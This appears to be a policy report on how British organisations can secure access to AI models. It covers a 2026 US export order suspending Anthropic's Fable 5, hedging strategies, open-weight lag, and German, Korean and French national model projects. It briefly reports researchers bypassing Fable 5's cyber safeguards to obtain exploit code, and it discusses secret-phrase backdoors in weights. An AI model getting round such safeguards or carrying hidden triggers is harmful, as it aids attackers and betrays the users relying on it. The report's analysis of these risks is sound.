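Fractile, OLIX and Lumai have chosen an easier market, because inference needs less software than training. They still have to show that their machines can run a very large model. Some inference chips are fast because they keep the model's weights in memory on the chip, but this memory is small. The American company Groq put about 230 megabytes on each of its first chips, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would need more than 4,300 of them. A buyer would have to compare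 the cost and power use of the whole system with those of one eight-chip Nvidia server.

Cosine will still need other chips to train its next model. The 2030 supercomputer will include new processors and "proven" ones, and the proven ones used for training will probably come from Nvidia or AMD.

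## What happens when a foreign supplier or government cuts access

On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control to stop foreigners using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two American AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. British customers lost access to both that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

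### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend networks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior US officials about this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company later tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If so, the order did very little to keep this capability from foreign attackers.

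The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21pm in Washington (10.21pm in London), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

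### A doubtful legal basis

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. According to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, from Cyber Security News, the letter was signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and relied on two provisions. One is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. The letter applied to British citizens even though Britain is not on that list.

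Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the power to do this. American rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user only types a question and reads the answer, without ever seeing the weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

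The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might distil the model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work out the source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as an export of this kind. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

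These doubts don't help British customers much, because Anthropic complied the same evening without waiting for a court. The doubts also concern answers sent over the internet, but sending the weights to a server in Britain is much more clearly an export. American officials would so have a stronger legal case for stopping a supplier from delivering its next model to a British data centre.

### What British users lost

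Accounts of the damage differ. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools they had built on Fable 5, but it names none of them. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, thinks the disruption was minimal because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days.

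Key is probably right. A hospital could hardly have tested a three-day-old model properly, and most customers could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before. The main exceptions would be companies whose software switched to the newest model automatically. The same order six months later would have done far more harm, because by then customers would have built a lot of work around Fable 5.

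Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. US officials indicated that they would probably lift the restrictions for all countries at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords exchange from 16 June in which one peer saw "no sinister or hidden agenda" because American companies had lost access too. The order was indeed not aimed at Britain. But Britain got no exemption, despite a close working relationship in which its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested both models before their release.

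### How access returned

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission also covered their foreign employees. A British engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again while British companies still could not.

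On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

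Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests made during routine coding and debugging, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. An agreement between Anthropic and the US government therefore left British programmers with a slightly less useful product.

Anthropic also promised the US government more early access to powerful new models. But it did not let Britain's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September, although similar American organisations had been able to, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

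### Five ways to obtain a model

A British organisation could get AI in several ways, each of which protects it against different disruptions. In the table, a halt to new chips means that the United States stops selling them to Britain. An end to software support means that British customers no longer get updates for their chips or models. The Lumen Sovereign column assumes that Cosine delivers the model and that the customer has installed it on its own servers.

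| Event | American model over the internet | American model hosted in Britain | Foreign open-weight model on British hardware | Lumen Sovereign | Contracts with several suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access withdrawn overnight | Stops | Stops on a public cloud; probably continues if air-gapped | Continues | Continues if the licence allows | Continues after a switch, unless Washington restricts them all |
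| Ban on military use | Supplier can close the account | Supplier can withhold new versions | Only a legal risk | Depends on Cosine and the starting model's licence | Customer can switch |
| No new chips | Little effect | Repairs and expansion become difficult | Repairs and expansion become difficult | The same, and the next version is harder to train | Little effect on models run abroad |
| Software support ends | Little effect while the service lasts | Security worsens and the model ages | Customer must maintain it | Cosine maintains the model but not the chip software | Customer can switch |
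| Hidden flaw in the weights | Supplier can fix it for everyone | Supplier can fix it, but isolated sites must install the fix | Customer must find and fix it | Cosine can retrain the model | Customer can compare models |

### If access stops overnight

Hosting an American model in Britain gives less protection than it seems to. The June order also cut off customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds, and on 30 June Anthropic promised only to restore it there "as quickly as possible". The controls covered exports and "in-country transfer", which in American export law means changing an item's user or use within a foreign country. The controls could therefore have affected copies already outside the United States.

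An air-gapped copy is safer because the supplier cannot switch it off remotely. The US government could still order the supplier to stop servicing it, and a British subsidiary of an American company would probably obey.

A downloaded open-weight model keeps working because nobody abroad controls the machine it runs on. In the March Commons debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, an MP proposed defining sovereign technology as something "a foreign power could not switch off". By that definition, a Chinese or American model downloaded to a server in Barrow is as sovereign as Lumen Sovereign.

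Lumen Sovereign would also keep running, but future versions could be at risk. The US Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter to any American company, including Cosine's parent, which is registered in Delaware. It is unclear whether the department could treat weights trained in Bristol as American technology. The department has no evident reason to try, but Cosine could reduce the risk by moving its parent company to Britain.

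Contracts with several suppliers protect a customer well when one supplier has a problem, but less well when the US government restricts several at once. In June the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* describes these partners as a small group of US companies and organisations. A British customer of both Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore have lost access to the newest models from each, though not to the older ones.

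Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each American supplier has a 10% chance of being unavailable in a crisis for its own reasons, and there is a 5% chance that Washington restricts them all. With *n* suppliers, the chance of losing every one is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^*n*.

This gives a 14.5% chance with one supplier, 6.0% with two and 5.1% with three. A fourth would make almost no difference, because the chance cannot fall below 5% unless the customer has a model that Washington cannot withdraw, such as an open-weight model on its own servers.

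Switching also takes work. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find all software that might call Fable 5, directly or indirectly, and to check whether a replacement would need new testing or break any promise to their own clients. A company could switch in hours if it did this before losing access, but might take weeks if it started afterwards.

### If the supplier forbids military use

A supplier that runs the model can block a request or close an account. If the customer runs an air-gapped copy, the supplier may not see how it is used, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, but it can still withhold the next version or train the model to refuse certain tasks.

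The developer of an open-weight model can ban a use in the licence but cannot enforce the ban technically. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once users have the weights. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation. A foreign developer might struggle to stop a British contractor that broke its licence, but a large company would not want to depend on that, and its lawyers would choose a model whose licence allowed defence work, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

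Lumen Sovereign could be subject to restrictions from the model it was built on. Some open-weight licences require anyone who modifies the model to pass on its rules about use. Meta's Llama licences, for example, did so and forbade military use, though Meta made an exception in 2024 for the United States and close allies including Britain. If Cosine started from a model with similar terms, the restriction on military use would also apply to a British submarine builder using Lumen Sovereign. Defence customers should therefore read the starting model's licence as well as Cosine's.

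### If chips or software support stop

A halt to chip sales would hardly affect a customer that uses an American model over the internet, because the chips running the model are in the United States. An organisation that fears losing its chip supply more than losing access to a foreign model would do better with a foreign service than with its own servers.

Customers with their own servers could keep running for some time. At the failure rates Meta has reported, an eight-chip server would run for more than a year on average between GPU or memory faults, so a few spare chips would keep a small site going for a long time. But a bank that wanted to double its number of servers would be affected immediately.

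If software support ended, connected systems would gradually become unsafe, and AI has shortened the time customers have to react. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A customer that no longer received updates would be exposed to every such attack. An air-gapped site would be safer, since an attacker would first have to get inside.

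Old software can also stop a customer from using new models. Programs such as vLLM, which run open-weight models, are often open source, so British engineers could maintain them. But a new model may need a feature that exists only in Nvidia's latest driver. The customer could then download the new weights but not run them well.

### If the weights contain a hidden flaw

Models that run on the supplier's servers are the easiest to update. Anthropic trained its new Fable 5 classifier within about two weeks and could apply it to every user at once. Customers did not have to install anything, though they could not inspect the weights.

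With an open-weight model, the customer has to find and fix any flaws. Thousands of other people may be testing the same weights, which helps, and the customer can keep the model away from sensitive systems until it has done its own tests. All this testing could still miss a deliberate backdoor that responds to a secret phrase.

Cosine could retrain Lumen Sovereign and send customers a repaired version. This would be easier with the original training data, which Cosine probably lacks if it started from someone else's model. Fewer people would have examined Lumen Sovereign than a popular open-weight model, so its flaws could also take longer to find.

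A customer with several models can give each of them the same task and investigate when their answers disagree. This works poorly if the models derive from the same earlier model. Cosine's Lumen Outpost and Cursor's Composer 2.5, for instance, come from companies in different countries, but both developers started from versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2. A flaw in Kimi K2 could appear in both products.

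### How quickly a held model falls behind

A downloaded model keeps its abilities but falls behind as developers elsewhere release better ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by looking back from each open-weight model to the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index.

When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier. That lag grows by a day for every day that nobody improves the model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. A customer still using the same weights on 4 November 2027 would be 429 days behind, or about 14 months.

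The lag also depends on the task and on which country's models a customer will accept.

| What the measure covers | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
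| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity for most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the long end of AISI's newer range, so it's hard to say whether the lag is still shrinking. Both are longer than the four-month average lag in general ability that Epoch AI found in May. A bank could probably accept a four-month lag when summarising documents, but a team defending a network would have more trouble with a seven-month lag because attackers may have access to the best models.

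In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, so a British customer that had permanently lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have downloaded a better model 145 days later. Customers unwilling to use a Chinese model would have waited until 1 December, when Amazon released Ergo, which matched Fable 5's score at its launch in June. By then Anthropic had released better models, so these customers would still have been behind competitors that could use them.

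Kimi K3.1 Pro is expensive to run. It has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they need 3,000 gigabytes of memory, which would take three eight-chip H200 servers, while Lumen Sovereign could fit on one. At 2025 prices, the three servers would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million.

Ergo is a closer rival to Lumen Sovereign. It has about 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, while Cosine plans to give Lumen Sovereign a trillion, with 49.2 billion active. The two should cost about the same to run, so Cosine will need to show that its model is better at customers' work or that the model's origin is easier to trust.

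How often a model is updated may matter more than how far it lags the frontier at launch. If Lumen Sovereign started 4 months behind and Cosine replaced it once a year, its lag would grow from 4 to 16 months before each replacement, an average of 10 months. A customer that installed a new open-weight model every 3 months, each 4 months behind when installed, would have an average lag of 5.5 months. Air-gapped sites may not be able to update that often, because each new model needs security checks.

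### China's draft export controls

Relying on open-weight models is safe only if developers keep publishing them, and many of the best come from China. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. The government would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, vital infrastructure or core government work.

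China's draft export rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also simplify licensing for open-source exports. A British company could therefore keep using the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even without the exemption, China could not remove them from a server in Britain.

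Access to future Chinese models is less certain. Even a simple licensing system would let officials delay or refuse a release, and Chinese developers might publish less to avoid trouble. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes transferring technology from giving access to a service. A developer could therefore find it easier to sell a model over the internet than to publish its weights. That would leave British users dependent on servers in China, which a defence contractor could not accept.

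China took comments on the draft until 15 November, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The exemption suggests that the government wants Chinese open-weight models to keep spreading abroad, at least for now.

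Releases of American open-weight models could stop too. Reddie notes that these models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain weights once people around the world have copied them. Washington could still stop a company before it published new weights. A customer that wants to rely on open weights should therefore keep copies of both American and Chinese models, and could add one from a French or Canadian developer.

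### Owning a model or borrowing one

The strongest argument for a domestic model concerns its origin. Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords in June that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models. He argued that the institute could lead a team to train a British one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from organisations such as the BBC and the Met Office. A developer that chose all the training data could tell a submarine builder exactly what the model was trained on, which Moonshot and Amazon are unlikely to do.

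Lumen Sovereign has this advantage only if Cosine controlled the training from the beginning or can account for the model it started from. Otherwise the customer may be paying for a modified Chinese model whose origin is no easier to trust.

Skills are another good argument for training a model in Britain. If foreign developers stopped publishing weights, a country whose engineers only knew how to install them would fall another twelve months behind the frontier every year. If British engineers could make improvements worth four months of frontier progress each year, the lag would grow by eight months a year instead. However, engineers can also learn much of this skill by retraining foreign models, as the team behind Thomson did with Qwen. A country needs people who have trained large models, but it does not need every defence contractor to buy those models.

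Some politicians hope that a domestic model would also give Britain more bargaining power. In its July report, *Science diplomacy* (2026), the Commons science and technology committee cited the June order when criticising the government's reliance on leverage. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said leverage "may not be sufficient". A ministry with a decent fallback can refuse a bad contract or wait out an 18-day ban. But it can get a fallback by downloading a free model such as Ergo, so Lumen Sovereign adds bargaining power only where it is better or more trustworthy than the free models.

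Keeping open-weight models and contracting with several suppliers costs much less than developing a model. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on Thomson, including research it can reuse, whereas the government is paying Doubleword £2 million to supply leading open-weight models for 18 months. The government could keep tested copies of the best open-weight models from several countries and rent closed models for work that needs the highest ability. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

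This combination would have handled the June order at least as well as Lumen Sovereign. A customer could have moved sensitive work to its own servers and used Opus 4.8 for the rest. It would also have coped with a supplier's ban on military use, provided at least one stored model had a suitable licence. It does worse against a deliberate backdoor or a long period in which nobody abroad publishes new weights.

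These two risks could justify paying much more for a British model in software that controls weapons or submarines, where a hidden flaw might kill people and the equipment stays in service for decades, but not for most banks and office work. Even for weapons and submarines, the ministry would not have to buy from Cosine, because the pooled open-weight model that CETaS proposes would also have a known origin. That model is not due until late 2027, so a contractor that needs one next year will have to choose between Lumen Sovereign and a foreign model.

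## How other countries organise national model consortia

Germany, South Korea and France get domestic language models in different ways. In Germany, a group of research institutes and start-ups trained one called Soofi S with public money. The South Korean government runs a contest in which company-led teams build rival models and officials eliminate the weaker ones. France has no consortium, and its armed forces ministry buys from Mistral, a commercial developer in Paris.

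| | Germany | South Korea | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A trade association coordinates the researchers | The science ministry runs the contest, and companies lead the teams | Mistral |
| Who pays | Economics ministry, about €20 million | The state supplies chips, and companies add their own money | Mistral's investors and customers, including the ministry |
| Who owns the weights | The consortium, which has promised to publish them | Each company | Mistral, which publishes some of its models |
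| What counts as home-made | Training in Germany, with a public record of the data | Weights trained from random starting values | A French supplier and French infrastructure |
| Chips | Up to 512 Nvidia B200s | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s in late 2026 | Mainly Nvidia |
| What they have delivered | One model with 31.6 billion parameters | Several models, one with 688 billion parameters | Models and assistants already on sale |
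| What the armed forces get | Nothing announced | Civilian models adapted through separate defence projects | A three-year framework agreement |

### Germany's research consortium

The KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, coordinates the Soofi project, in which six research institutions and two start-ups are building a model. Germany's economics ministry has contributed about €20 million, according to *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026). By contrast, most of Cosine's partners are potential customers.

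Deutsche Telekom won a contract worth tens of millions of euros to supply computing power from its data centre in Munich (Deutsche Telekom, 2025). In November 2025, it said the goal was a model with about 100 billion parameters. Soofi S is less than a third of that size and uses only 3.2 billion parameters for each token.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that training ran from 24 March to 13 May 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips and took about 253,000 GPU-hours. Ermisch gives a maximum of 1,024 chips, but Droste and colleagues did the training, so their figure is probably more reliable. The team began with 20 trillion tokens of varied text, continued with 6.6 trillion tokens of better text and finished with 0.1 trillion tokens that included very long documents. The German share rose from 7% of the first mixture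 to 15% of the second. Good German text is scarce, so the team repeated some of the best about eight times and added machine translations from English.

By the usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about

6 × 3.2 × 10^9 × 2.67 × 10^13 ≈ 5.1 × 10^23 operations.

That is roughly 70% of what Cosine could get from its grant on Isambard-AI. Cosine could therefore have trained a model like Soofi S from scratch and kept a record of every source. It would have been much weaker than a good trillion-parameter model, but its origin would have been clear.

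The final run was probably a small part of the project's cost. If a B200 rents for about $4 an hour, 253,000 hours would cost about $1 million. The rest would have gone on staff, data, experiments and chips reserved for other runs.

Some critics thought the consortium had used its computing power badly, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed training budget gets the best model from about 20 tokens per parameter. Soofi S was trained on about 840 tokens per parameter. A larger model trained on less text might have scored higher for the same money, but each answer would have cost more to produce. A company that plans to run the model on its own chips for years could sensibly prefer the smaller one. Michael Fromm, one of the project's technical leads, defended the choice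 by arguing that the 2022 finding does not apply to mixture-of-experts models.

Soofi S depends heavily on Nvidia. The team trained it from random weights but used the unmodified design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, partly because existing software could already run that design efficiently. The team also used Nvidia's training software and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Nvidia's public datasets supplied about 19 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens in the first data mixture. The model is German because of the people who trained it, the data centre and the extra German text.

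The German government is adding to this dependence. On 19 October 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros, to bring more chips to Germany. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, a collection of statements from researchers, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered the partnership sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software.

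### How good Soofi S is

Droste and colleagues tested Soofi S against 15 other models, all before post-training. The scores below are averages over many tests, in per cent.

| Model | Country | Total parameters | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | China | 35 billion | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Soofi S | Germany | 31.6 billion | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 3 | United States | 27 billion | 79.0 | 85.1 |
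| Ministral 3 | France | 14 billion | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | United States | 31.6 billion | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Apertus | Switzerland | 70 billion | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| Olmo 3 | United States | 32 billion | 75.8 | 74.7 |

The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative because the two models have the same design and differ mainly in their training data. The German team's data raised the German average by 4.6 points without lowering the English one. But Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba that also uses about three billion parameters per token, is better in both languages, so a German company that only wants the best small model would still choose it.

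Some of Soofi S's scores may overstate its ability, because the team deliberately trained it on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. It beat Nemotron by 73.8% to 72.2% on HumanEval, an old and widely copied programming test, but lost by 31.0% to 38.1% on LBPP, a programming test designed to avoid questions already in models' training data. The Decoder also reports that Soofi S does poorly on long documents. When asked to pick out the most frequent words in a text of more than 32,000 tokens, it got about 3% right, while Nemotron got at least 60%.

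The team also trained the model on reworded test questions by mistake. GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, has no practice section, and the website that hosts it labels the whole test "train" by default. The team's software selected data by that label, so it included the reworded questions in the training data. The model's GPQA score then rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, slowly enough that nobody on the team was suspicious. Outsiders found the questions in the published data soon after the July announcement. The team removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models, and the table shows these new averages.

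This is a good reason to publish training data. If Cosine made the same mistake with Lumen Sovereign and kept its data secret, coalition members would see a high score but could not easily find out why.

The consortium has promised to publish the weights, some intermediate checkpoints and the training code. It has listed every data source and how many tokens came from each. Anyone can obtain about 99% of the training mixture. The main exception is a commercial archive of German newspapers, which the team may not redistribute. In July, Soofi said on its website that it was testing the model with industrial partners and had not yet released it for general use. According to Ermisch, it was still preparing the release in September.

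Soofi's next steps are also unclear. The Decoder reported in July that a larger model, Soofi L, was already in training, but Ermisch wrote in September that the consortium would concentrate on larger models if the project continued. Soofi advertises its first model for technical documents, programming and similar industrial work. It has announced no role for the German armed forces, though they, like anyone else, could download the weights once these are public.

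### South Korea's contest

South Korea announced its project in June 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company. Inven Global reports that fifteen teams applied and the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Each team combines companies, and often universities, under one leader. The ministry gives the teams computing time, periodically evaluates their models and drops teams whose models fail.

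The first evaluation, which ended on 15 January 2026, eliminated two contenders instead of the expected one. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs South Korea's largest search engine, scored well enough on the benchmarks to continue, according to Digital Today, but failed the ministry's test of independence.

The ministry requires teams to build their models "from scratch". They may use an open-source design, but must show that they reset the weights and retrained them on their own data, according to The Asia Business Daily. Naver had used unchanged weights from the vision encoder of Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process, and is separate from the model's main network. Naver replied that it had its own encoder, but it was still eliminated.

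Soofi S's weights would meet this rule, but its reliance on Nvidia's datasets might lead to a dispute over what counts as "own data". Lumen Sovereign would fail if Cosine enlarged another developer's open-weight model, which is the most likely reading of its plan.

### How to tell whether weights are copied

People outside the government noticed the similarity between the two encoders by comparing their weights, as The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* explains. They used two standard measures. The first, cosine similarity, treats the weights as two long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

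cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²).

The result is 1 if the lists are identical or differ only in scale. Two networks that start training from different random numbers usually score close to 0 on their main weights, even if they do the same job equally well, because training can store the same skill in countless ways. A score near 1 across millions of main weights is therefore very hard to explain without copying.

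Cosine similarity can mislead when all the numbers are close to the same value. The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one tends to be low where the other is high. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, and is −0.5 for the same lists.

In another dispute that winter, the head of a Korean AI start-up accused Upstage of building its model on a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air, partly because some of the two models' parameters had a high cosine similarity. But these parameters were scaling factors, which are similar in many unrelated models. Upstage showed outsiders its training records, and the accuser apologised.

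Cosine could let an independent laboratory run the same comparison on Lumen Sovereign without publishing the weights. The comparison would take hours rather than months. If Lumen Sovereign came from a known open-weight model, its attention layers and copied experts would probably still resemble the original after further training. The comparison would not reveal what was in the training data, or whether Cosine had trained its model on another model's answers.

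The Korean rule also shows the value of defining the test early. The ministry had discussed the evaluation criteria with all five teams, yet people were still arguing about what "from scratch" meant after the teams had finished their first models. Naver could have replaced one encoder fairly easily if it had known this would decide the result.

### Why the best-scoring model lost

The ministry filled one of the vacant places with Motif Technologies, a start-up. In August Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of difficult tests. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that this score ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, but the ministry still eliminated Motif.

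The scoring system explains why. The ministry gave 40 of the 100 points for benchmarks, 35 for outside experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. The international index was worth only 25 points, of which Motif got 11.9 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). The ministry seems to have divided the index score by about four. The other three teams averaged about 8.7 points, so Motif's lead of roughly 12 points on the index was worth only about 3 in the contest. Motif could have lost that lead on usability, where Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said it had done worse than its rivals.

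The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public. Their opinions are relevant because money spent on a national model is wasted if nobody wants to use it. But LG and SK Telecom can build a polished service more easily than a start-up can, because they have more staff and customers. Upstage stayed in the competition without coming first in any of the five published categories. The ministry praised its work with the Korean web portal Daum and the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI.

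The remaining teams are working on a scale closer to Cosine's than to Soofi's. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026). *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) compares the models of all four second-round teams using technical material the teams published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The ministry plans to choose two finalists at the end of 2026, according to *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026). In August, it had not decided whether the project would continue after that.

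Teams eliminated from the main contest can still win government work, so the government can keep using their skills. In September a Naver-led group of 32 companies and institutions beat one led by SK Telecom for a state project to build a cybersecurity model, with up to 256 Nvidia chips (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026)).

### What the South Korean armed forces get

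The contest is a civilian project, but South Korea's defence ministry plans to use civilian models. In July its head of AI planning, Jeon Jun-beom, said that adapting proven models was more realistic than building its own, given the time and money available (남, 2026, *국방부 "민간 모델로 한국형 통합 플랫폼 구축"*). Babcock wants something similar from Cosine, except that South Korea has several finished models to choose from.

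The defence ministry has also tendered for technology to add a large language model to its command-and-control system, which commanders use to follow events and give orders. 강 (2026) reports two bids in *'국방 특화 LLM' 사업 승자는…LIG·삼성SDS 컨소 vs 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소 격돌*, one from the arms maker LIG with Samsung SDS and SK Telecom, and the other from its competitor Hanwha with Naver Cloud. Naver was able to bid even though it had failed the science ministry's origin test six months earlier.

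SK Telecom is also developing a small language model for closed military networks, according to 서울신문's *AI가 이끄는 전쟁… 국내 기업 ‘국방 AX’ 경쟁 불붙었다* (2026). *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표* (유, 2026) attributes the companies' interest partly to security and data sovereignty concerns that limit the use of foreign AI in defence.

The tender brings arms makers and model developers together to do a specific job. Each bidder has to say what its system will do, so the ministry can compare two bids on that basis. In the UK, BAE and Babcock are helping to design Lumen Sovereign, but the Ministry of Defence has not asked anyone to supply a system based on it.

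### France's contract with Mistral

On 8 January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Under the agreement, the armed forces and several public bodies can use Mistral's models, software and services. These bodies include the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads.

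According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, the agreement took effect in December 2025 and lasts three years. It gives the forces general-purpose models, AI assistants and document search tools, which they can run on their own premises or in a private cloud (servers reserved for one customer).

A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so a regiment or laboratory does not have to negotiate its own contract. It is firmer than a memorandum of understanding but may commit the buyer to very little until someone places an order. The ministry does not appear to have published its expected spending.

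AMIAD, the ministry's defence AI agency, which France created in May 2024, oversees the agreement. It also works on a separate contract under which Airbus can earn up to €50 million for putting AI into weapons, communications and other military systems (Airbus, 2025). France thus buys models from one company and pays another to build AI into equipment. Britain's contract with Arondite, for similar integration work, is much smaller, at £3.1 million.

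Mistral also works with Helsing, a Munich defence company that makes drones and military software. In February 2025 they announced a partnership to develop vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into commands for a machine such as a drone. This work is much closer to combat than document search is. The companies gave no price or delivery date, and it is unclear how far the work has got.

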